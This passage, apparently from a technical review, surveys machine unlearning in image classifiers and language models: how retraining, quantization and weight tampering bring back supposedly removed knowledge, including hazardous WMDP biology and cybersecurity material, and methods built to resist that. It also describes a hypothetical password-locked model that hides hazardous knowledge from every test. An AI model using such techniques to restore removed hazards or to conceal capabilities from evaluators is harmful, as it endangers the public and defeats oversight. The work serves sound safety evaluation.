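which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling had moved the weights only a short way. Fine-tuning with weight decay, and a similar method that pushes many weights towards zero, had moved them further, and these models recovered less of the forget set.

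The other diagnostic is *linear mode connectivity*. It looks at the models that lie on a straight line between the original and the unlearned one,

$$\theta(m) = (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + m\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}},$$

where $m$ runs from 0 to 1. At $m = 0.5$, for example, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. The team measured the accuracy of these blended models. Between the original and the retrained model, accuracy collapsed partway along the line, even though both endpoints worked well. There was no such barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model, so ordinary training could move from one to the other without passing through a region where the model performs badly.

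The distance between a model's weights and the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than connectivity did. The clearest evidence came from a method the team designed to create a barrier. It produced a larger barrier than the other unlearning methods but left the weights fairly close to the original, and its models recovered more during relearning than those whose weights had moved further.

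Rounding a language model's weights to fewer bits can bring back unlearned knowledge, possibly because it cancels small changes that unlearning made to the weights. But when the team tried this on their classifiers, accuracy on the forget set stayed about the same until the weights had roughly 8 bits each, at which point the models stopped working altogether.

The distance between a model's weights and the original's is a useful warning sign, but it can't prove that the information is gone. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output. A short distance isn't conclusive either, because Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost identical weights and similar test error yet differ greatly in how well they withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The link between distance and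 resistance to relearning was observed across roughly a dozen methods. Siddiqui and colleagues added support by building methods that push the weights away from the original and finding that these generally resisted relearning better.

### Rebuilding a whole category

More recent work has tested models that had to forget an entire category. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the final layer uses these to choose a category. If pictures of the forgotten category still have similar features, a new final layer may be enough to recognise them again.

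In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) tested whether classifiers keep what they seem to have forgotten, without training them further. They averaged the features of five images from the forgotten category and blended this average into the final layer's weights for that category. They allowed accuracy on the retained training images to fall by at most one percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, with one forgotten category, this raised accuracy on that category from zero to 95.3% for SalUn and to 83.8% for DELETE, a newer method that trains a model to copy parts of the original model's outputs. But it also raised the retrained model's accuracy from zero to 58.7%. That model had been trained without the category, so it had nothing to recover, but the features it had learned from the other nine categories were good enough to separate the tenth. For example, a network that can tell dogs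 from deer already has much of what it needs to recognise horses.

Only recovery beyond the retrained model's is therefore evidence of retained information. DELETE recovered 25 points more than the retrained model on CIFAR-10, but with ten forgotten categories on CIFAR-100, it recovered 31.7% and the retrained model recovered 44.6%. SalUn recovered only 11.7% there, but it had also lost most of its accuracy on the retained categories, so its low recovery isn't evidence of good unlearning. Ha and colleagues, however, count any recovery as a weakness. They propose a method that scatters the forgotten category's features, which reduced recovery on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%. That may suit someone who wants the category to stay unrecognisable, but it also makes the model behave very differently from one that never trained on the category.

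In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) ran the test without even the five images. They generated random lists of features and used the unlearned model's final layer to sort them into the retained categories. They kept the most confidently classified lists as examples of those categories, relabelled the least confidently classified ones as the forgotten category, and trained only the final layer on this artificial data. They used real images only to measure the result.

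The table shows accuracy on the forgotten category after this test, in per cent, averaged over ten ResNet-18 models that had each forgotten a different category. Before the test, no average was above 9%. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. Bad Teacher is a method that trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
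|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| Gradient difference | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

Bad Teacher is the only method in the table that recovered more than the retrained model on all three datasets. SCRUB matched the retrained model on CIFAR-10, exceeded it by 28 points on CIFAR-100 and fell slightly below it on TinyImageNet. SalUn greatly exceeded the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but did not exceed it on the other two datasets. Whether a method is found to keep or remove a category can therefore depend on the dataset.

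The recovery also had a cost. On CIFAR-100, the test lowered the retrained model's accuracy on the retained categories from 80.2% to 72.6%. Dehghani and colleagues account for this with a score that combines the gain and the loss. Write $R_f$ for the rise in accuracy on the forgotten category and $R_r$ for one minus any fall in accuracy on the retained categories, both as fractions. The score is

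$$\text{RS} = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f},$$

which is low if either part is low. They then subtract the retrained model's score for the same category.

For each method, they report the largest difference found for any category, to show the worst case. By that measure, all ten methods left more to recover than retraining did on all three datasets. But the largest of ten differences will usually be above zero even if a method is no worse than retraining on average. On TinyImageNet, eight of the ten methods left less to recover than retraining did on average. The worst case matters to a company that promises to delete a particular person's data, but it exaggerates how much these methods typically keep.

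The size of the excess also depends on how researchers run the test. Dehghani and colleagues repeated the five-image test on CIFAR-10 and got an average of 10.5% for the retrained model, far below the 58.7% that Ha and colleagues reported. DELETE averaged 75.9%, not much lower than before, so its excess over retraining grew from 25 points to 65. The teams used different categories and may have blended the new weights into the final layer differently. Both comparisons suggest that DELETE kept information about CIFAR-10 categories, but they give very different estimates of how much.

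Removed concepts can return in image generators too. Dehghani and colleagues cite work in which further training brought them back, even when the training prompts were unrelated to them. But a generator may be able to rebuild a concept from related material it was meant to keep, so the concept's return needs the same comparison with a retrained model before it counts as evidence of hidden memory.

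## Is hazardous knowledge removed from a language model or only hidden?

A large language model usually has no retrained version for comparison, so testers need another way to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger do this by choosing the test questions carefully.

### Splitting the facts in two

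The test starts with a list of facts where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't reveal that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The tester makes the model unlearn the whole list, then randomly splits the list into two parts, $T$ and $V$. The tester then retrains the unlearned model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$.

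Retraining on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$, because $T$ contains no information about them. If the model gets them right again after retraining, they must still have been in its weights. The tester can therefore retrain for much longer than in an ordinary relearning test, where the model would eventually learn the answers from the retraining data. The test works because unlearning tends to make a model worse at a whole kind of question, and retraining on some of those questions can undo the effect on the rest.

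Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format counts on both sides.

Suppose the unlearned model scores 0.56 on $V$ after retraining and the original scores 0.64. The recovery rate is 0.56/0.64 = 0.875. But guessing among four options would score 0.25, and subtracting that from both figures gives 0.31/0.39, or about 0.79. The correction matters more when a model recovers little. If unlearning had removed every fact, the model would still score 0.25, and its uncorrected recovery rate would be 0.25/0.64, or about 0.39, instead of zero.

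### Results on four kinds of facts

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The table covers settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Original training | At least 88% |
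| MMLU | Exam questions from subjects with little in common | Original training | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions without near-duplicates | Original training | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Extra fine-tuning | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two |

WMDP needed filtering because some of its questions rely on the same facts, so retraining on one could have taught the model the answer to another. Only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. The filter also removed questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code does. The results therefore apply to facts, not to skills like programming, which are hard to split into independent halves.

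On the Years dataset, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates even after Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining often recovered the forgotten information even when they dropped the retain loss. The need to protect the model's other abilities therefore doesn't fully explain why the unlearning methods failed.

The results were different for the birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. A model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% after retraining on $T$, which confirms that the facts were nearly independent. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% means that the unlearned model did about as badly as one that had never seen them, so gradient difference may have removed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially,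 which makes those changes easier to reverse. If so, a benchmark like TOFU, which also relies on fine-tuned facts, could make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the split-fact test on Llama-3.1-8B and published accuracies for each subject. The last two columns of the table below show accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy, first unadjusted and then with the 25% expected from guessing subtracted from both accuracies. The last row shows the combination most resistant to retraining among those they tried on cybersecurity.

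| Method and subject | Original (%) | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) | Share recovered | Share above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| RMU, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best new combination, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

RMU's lower figure for biology may reflect damage to the model rather than better removal. In that run, RMU also cut MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 45.5%, and a damaged model may fail to use knowledge it still has. The new combination kept MMLU accuracy at 64.7%, so damage is a less likely explanation for its low recovery.

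### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether loosely related public information could restore forgotten knowledge, since an attacker may not have much of the data the model was made to forget. They used unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B to remove WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, then briefly trained the models on general background that didn't answer any of the test questions. To measure recovery, they removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had another language model grade the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after the brief retraining, close to the original model's grade.

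This is weaker evidence than the split-fact test because the grade depends on whether a reply is relevant and readable. Gradient ascent can leave a model producing near-gibberish, so the grade may rise partly because the model writes readable text again. The team also found that RMU models recovered on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion.

In other experiments, the team tried to recover the titles of invented authors' books and the name of a Harry Potter character from text that didn't contain them. They succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. The drop seems to contradict the Years result, but the team had fine-tuned the models on this material first, and the birthday experiment suggests that material learned this way is easier to remove.

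A small experiment shows how retraining on related text might restore unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then made it unlearn them. Next, they retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" again in 100% of tests when the pair had appeared seven times in the lists, 23% when it had appeared three times, and none when it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them.

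Text that brings back forgotten material may not need to share its topic. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on a closer topic brought back more. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models got more training steps than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and took its best score, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as text about the books.

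Yoon and colleagues then made a Llama-2 model forget the full names of some of the authors in the TOFU dataset, and retrained it separately on two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, and its text even included their names. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. Retraining on the second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the names, while the second recovered names within a few training steps. The team's explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the repeated wording, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names less.

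This also applies to the split-fact test, where $T$ and $V$ share a format. Much of the recovery may come from practising that format. The conclusion holds because the answers still have to come from the weights, but a tester who retrains in an unsuitable format could miss knowledge that remains in them.

### Changing the weights as a way to evaluate a model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn WMDP's biology material, producing 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried eleven ways to bring the knowledge back. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's activations or weights.

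The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions and, for comparison, on MMLU. For each of five methods, it includes the version that best balances forgetting and general ability. Representation Rerouting is the Circuit Breakers method that Siddiqui and colleagues tried on image classifiers.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | MMLU |
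|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |

Resistance to prompt attacks was a poor indicator of whether the knowledge had been removed. With Representation Rerouting, the best prompt attack gained 2 points, while the best change to the model gained 40. Only TAR resisted the attacks well, but the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model, so it had lost much of its ability to write.

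Retraining took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of the examples came from the biology papers in the forget set, so this experiment, unlike the split-fact test, doesn't rule out that the models learned the material anew. But one step on a few dozen passages is unlikely to teach a model enough new biology to answer questions across the field, so most of the gain was probably recovered knowledge.

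Che and colleagues argue that such tests are useful even if a company never releases its weights. Testers can't try every prompt, so the best prompt they find only shows the least that a user could extract. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks, and in 60 it did at least as well as undisclosed attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. A brief retraining therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might reveal, and for some models a very cautious one, as the 38-point gap for Representation Rerouting shows. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many of these attacks in one toolkit, which also measures how useful the altered model remains.

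### Forgetting undone by rounding

Further training always leaves some doubt about what the model learned from the new data. Plain rounding avoids this, because it adds no data at all. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, and people who run models on small machines use it routinely. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight $w$ with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

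where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a group of weights.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. The unlearning methods were variants of gradient ascent and NPO that also protect the model's other abilities. At full precision, these models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantization to 4 bits, they kept 83%, while quantization to 8 bits made little difference.

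The likely reason is that unlearning had barely changed the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits, the rounding step $\Delta$ is 25, so if unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 34, both values round to 25 and the change is lost. At 8 bits, $\Delta$ is about 1.6, so the two values round to 29.7 and 34.4 and the change survives. The unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the original when both are rounded to 4 bits, but not when both are rounded to 8.

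These experiments also included a retrained model for comparison. On a 100-point measure of how closely a model continues passages from the books word for word, the retrained model scored 14.3 and a model unlearned with one version of gradient ascent scored 13.0, so unlearning looked complete. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the retrained model scored 13.6 and the unlearned model scored 75.6.

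Zhang and colleagues had first fine-tuned their models on the news and books, so material from fine-tuning isn't always as easy to remove as the birthdays were. But their main tests didn't cover hazardous knowledge, and Siddiqui and colleagues saw no such effect when they rounded the weights of image classifiers. The failure depends on how far the unlearning method moves the weights.

### Why the knowledge stays in the weights

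Small changes to the weights can be enough to stop a model from giving an answer if they add something that works against it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this in individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's contribution to a forgotten answer $y$ as

$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer given the question $x$. A positive value means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes the answer less likely.

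In models with 3 billion weights that had unlearned facts about celebrities, the team found that neurons' negative contributions to the right answer's score grew more than the positive ones shrank. This suggests that unlearning suppressed the facts more than it erased them. Suppose some neurons together add 5 points to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could reduce those 5 points to zero, or leave them alone and make other neurons subtract 6. The answer disappears in both cases, but in the second, any later training that weakens the suppressing neurons will bring it back.

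To test this explanation, the team added a penalty that keeps the negative contributions from growing. They retrained each Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and measured accuracy on the rest, which had been 0% after unlearning. Accuracy rose to 48% with ordinary gradient difference but only to 15% with the penalty, which supports the explanation. However, it rose to only 18% with NPO, which has no such penalty, so suppressing neurons can't account for all the differences between methods.

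In very small networks, researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise whether a list of true and false values satisfied at least one of several rules, such as "the first, fourth, sixth and ninth values are all true". Each rule leaves a visible pattern in the first layer.

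Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising one of the rules but left its pattern almost untouched. The distance from the original pattern was at most 0.002, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The team then trained the networks only on the other rules, and 46% regained the erased rule within 60 passes. For comparison, the team trained new networks to copy the original on everything except that rule. Their distance was about 1, and none regained the rule after the same training.

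For a related method that also left the pattern nearly intact, the team found that this retraining moved the weights in a direction almost exactly parallel to the change unlearning had made. Random drift wouldn't produce that alignment, so training on other rules seems to move the weights back towards their old arrangement, as training on retained images may do in classifiers.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for large models. A language model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. They found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is roughly

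$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $t$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed less than 5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

This suggests aiming unlearning at the minor directions. With RMU, doing so alone lowered cybersecurity accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. An older technique that removes the dominant directions from each training update lowered it to 50.5%, and combining the two lowered it to 43.3%. The dominant directions therefore probably matter, but changing which directions the unlearning loss acts on isn't enough to stop the knowledge from returning.

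### When nothing comes back

A failed attempt to recover knowledge is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tester may have used the wrong training settings. Deeb and Roger tried many settings on RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training, and eventually recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

The model may also be too damaged to answer. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had wrecked, and the models' accuracy on the forgotten material rose by at most 1.2 points. This doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because the models remained broken. A tester could also mistake a general recovery for the return of hidden knowledge. Retraining a Zephyr model that had collapsed after gradient ascent partly repaired its general ability but didn't specifically restore the targeted knowledge. Testers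 therefore also need to measure unrelated abilities before and after retraining.

A model might also suppress each fact separately, in which case retraining on $T$ would not help it recall $V$. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held them all. Accuracy was 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and 82% on similar ones to be kept. Retraining on $T$ raised accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten to 83%. The test detected the hidden knowledge in this case, though suppression that arises in ordinary unlearning might be harder to undo.

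Hidden knowledge is harder to detect when it is protected by a password. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer hazardous questions only if the prompt contains a long secret password, and makes this restriction very hard to undo by further training. Without the password, the model would score about 25% on WMDP, rewording the questions wouldn't help, and retraining on $T$ would recover nothing. The model would pass every test here that looks for hidden knowledge, yet anyone with the password could get all of it. An unlearning method might also create such a restriction by accident, with a password that nobody knows.

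This is a remote concern for most current methods, because ordinary retraining undoes whatever hiding they do. It becomes more serious as methods get better at resisting retraining. The 31.6% that Xiao and colleagues measured for their best combination could mean that most of the cybersecurity facts are gone, or that they are still in the model but hidden in a way that retraining is less able to undo.

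## Can unlearning be made to withstand further training?

The further unlearning moved an image classifier's weights from their original values, the less later training brought back of what the classifier had forgotten. Siddiqui and colleagues based three new unlearning methods on this observation. Developers of language models have tried similar ideas and some quite different ones. The methods that best withstand further training are the ones closest to retraining the model.

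### Pushing a classifier's weights away

The simplest of the three methods is *noise and repair*. It adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, to every weight and then trains the model on the retain set. The noise damages everything the model has learned, but the repair uses only the retained images.

Another method rewards distance directly. It minimises

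$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Neither this method nor noise and repair trains on the forget set at all.

The remaining method tries to build a barrier of high loss between the current weights and the original ones. At each step it raises the loss of the model halfway between them, on both the retain set and the forget set. It also lowers the current model's loss on the retain set, so that only the halfway model gets worse.

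Noise and distance worked much better than the barrier. The table shows the results, in per cent, for noise and repair on the 500 atypical CIFAR-10 aeroplanes. "Further training" means ten more passes over the retain set.

| Passes of repair | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after further training | Test accuracy after unlearning | Test accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
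| 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 84.5 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

The retrained model stayed just under 50% on these aeroplanes, so the noise-and-repair models still recovered something, but SCRUB models recovered nearly everything. Noise and repair was also quick, giving almost the same resistance after one pass as after 100, whereas fine-tuning with weight decay needed all 100 passes to get down to 66%. Speed matters here because 100 passes of unlearning took about 2.5 hours, while training the original model took only 3.

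Test accuracy was 84% to 86% after noise and repair, compared with about 94% for a model that unlearning had hardly changed. The ten extra passes brought it back to about 90%. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods: those that resisted further training best had the lowest test accuracy.

The methods were also sensitive to their settings. The distance reward lost its resistance to further training when the team applied it to the larger ResNet-34 without retuning it. The barrier method did well on CIFAR-100 despite doing poorly on CIFAR-10. On the larger photographs of Imagenette, forget accuracy after further training was 79% with noise and 74% with the distance reward, compared with 64% for the retrained model and 93% for SCRUB.

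A later method, in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, spreads the noise over many small steps. Each step shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little randomness. With nothing to counteract them, enough of these steps would turn the network back into an untrained one.

### Rehearsing the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) takes another approach, which is to simulate further training and prepare the model for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) built it for language models whose weights are public. It starts from a model that has already unlearned the material. At each step, TAR picks one of several simulated attacks and runs a few steps of it on a copy of the model. It then measures how much of the unwanted behaviour the copy shows, and adjusts the real model so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, it minimises

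$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[ L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big) \right],$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still behaves safely. For unlearning, "safely" can mean that its predictions on the forgotten material are close to an even spread. Another term keeps the activations near those of the starting model so that it doesn't collapse. Working out exactly how each weight affects the result of a whole simulated attack would take too much computation, so TAR uses an approximation.

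*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that attackers could not remove safeguards built with its method, TAR, even after thousands of training steps. Siddiqui and colleagues tried TAR on their classifiers, applying it after SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or noise and repair. It added no resistance in any of the three cases and took about nine hours, three times as long as training the original model. The distance reward and the barrier method made models much more resistant when applied after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. The barrier method may therefore be more useful as a second stage than on its own.

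TAR has had mixed results on language models. In tests by Che and colleagues, it resisted attacks well but left the model barely able to write. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run. They also cite two earlier sets of tests in which it resisted further training poorly and damaged unrelated abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that TAR had trained to keep refusing harmful requests.

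A general weakness of TAR is that it simulates only chosen attacks, and a real attacker can choose others. Tests of tamper resistance have the same problem. *TamperBench* describes a crisis in evaluating tamper resistance, because papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models to make results comparable. Until more defences go through a common test of this kind, it is hard to compare claims about how many training steps each one survives.

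### Flat regions and layers

*Sharpness-aware training* drops the simulated attacks and guards against every small change to the weights. Chongyu Fan and colleagues proposed it for unlearning in 2025. If $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has forgotten, the method minimises

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is the size of the largest change considered. The aim is to reach a flat region, where the model still fails on the forgotten material after any small change to its weights.

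In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training pushes the weights further than $\rho$. They used small models that had to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. They tried eight values of $\rho$, from 0.001 to 0.1, and then trained the models on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps. With longer training, the sharpness-aware models regained much of what they had forgotten, as did models treated with RepNoise.

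*Layered unlearning*, also from 2025, splits the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. The first stage trains the model to forget part A while continuing to train it on part B, and the second trains it to forget both. Because the first stage trained the model to retain B without A, an attacker who later retrains it on B should recover less of A.

The protection works in only one direction because the model was never trained to retain A without B. An attacker's sample may also contain some of each part, as the random halves in the split-fact test would. O'Brien and colleagues cite the work as part of the evidence that the best methods of this type withstood training on no more than dozens or hundreds of examples.

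### Editing directions that an attacker doesn't use

Xiao and colleagues traced quick recovery to the few dominant directions in a language model's activations, and reduced it by steering unlearning away from them. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in a different way and used it to build a faster method.

They took the *principal components* of the activations on the forget text, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions for the WMDP biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text. These top directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while the minor directions corresponded to much more specific things, such as the name of a virus strain. Changing the top directions therefore harms ordinary abilities and removes little that is specific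 to the hazard.

An attacker's training also relies on these top directions. In a simulated attack, the top 50 accounted for 34% of the weight change measured across the leading directions analysed. The share was 33% to 41% for the existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

RepSelect first trains a small removable add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, so that the relevant activations are there to change. It then computes the usual unlearning update and weakens its dominant components. For a vector $a$ with dominant directions $v_i$ of strength $\lambda_i$, the filtered version is

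$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths and $k$ is normally 512. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest one, its component shrinks to a tenth. The weakest of the $k$ directions, and everything outside them, stays as it was. One pass over the data is enough, and a run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

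Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with gradient difference, RMU, NPO and two other methods on three models and five datasets. They tuned every method to do well after an attack, and stopped unlearning once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount. They then retrained each model for ten passes on material similar to what had been unlearned and tested it on separate questions. They reported the attacker's best result from the whole run to be cautious.

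After this attack, the drop in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best competing method. RepSelect also kept MMLU accuracy within one or two points of the original model's. An attack designed to exploit how RepSelect works did no better than ordinary retraining.

The ratio may sound more impressive than it is, because the competing methods achieved very little under such a strict limit on side effects. If the best of them lowered the probability by half a percentage point after the attack, a drop 40 times as large would be 20 points. The attacks were also small. For WMDP biology, the attacker had 282 short texts and the test had 95 questions. The result is good evidence that the choice of direction matters, but a determined attacker could train on far more text.

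### Copying only what the model shows

All of these methods modify the original weights. To test whether this is the problem, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that would be impossible with a normal-sized language model. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model is what retraining without the forget set would produce.

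They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve a better result. But when the team retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A freshly initialised network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The arithmetic experiment showed the same pattern.

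The copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from their starting weights. This is the clearest evidence from a language model that a model can behave like a retrained one without having forgotten.

It also suggests a remedy. *Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result into a new network. That network learns from the unlearned model's outputs but never receives the weights in which the hidden knowledge remains.

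This worked with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards an even spread. The team tried ten learning rates for the attack and counted the most damaging one at each point. The distilled models relearned far more slowly than the models that were only unlearned, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never trained on the forgotten material. The weakest result was with RMU on arithmetic, where the distilled model inherited its teacher's faults. The RMU teacher got only 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 7% of the problems it should have forgotten, compared with 80% and 1% for MaxEnt.

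Distilling into a fresh network takes about as much computation as training from scratch. To reduce this, the team developed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a set of random starting weights, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained task or has gone through the training data once.

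Damaging the model more made it more resistant to further training, but it also needed more repair. The relationship was roughly linear for Korean, while for arithmetic little changed until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The noise mattered less than the shrinking, and setting $\beta$ to zero also worked.

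Like the noise and repair that Siddiqui and colleagues used on classifiers, UNDO damages the whole network and rebuilds only part of what it had learned. But their classifiers are repaired by training on the retained images and their labels, so somebody has to know which images those are. Nobody can sort a language model's entire training data that reliably. In UNDO, some of the repair text can be hazardous, because the student learns to match the unlearned model's poor predictions on it instead of learning the text itself. Developers therefore only need to label enough text for the initial unlearning, which in these experiments was about 0.01% of the training data.

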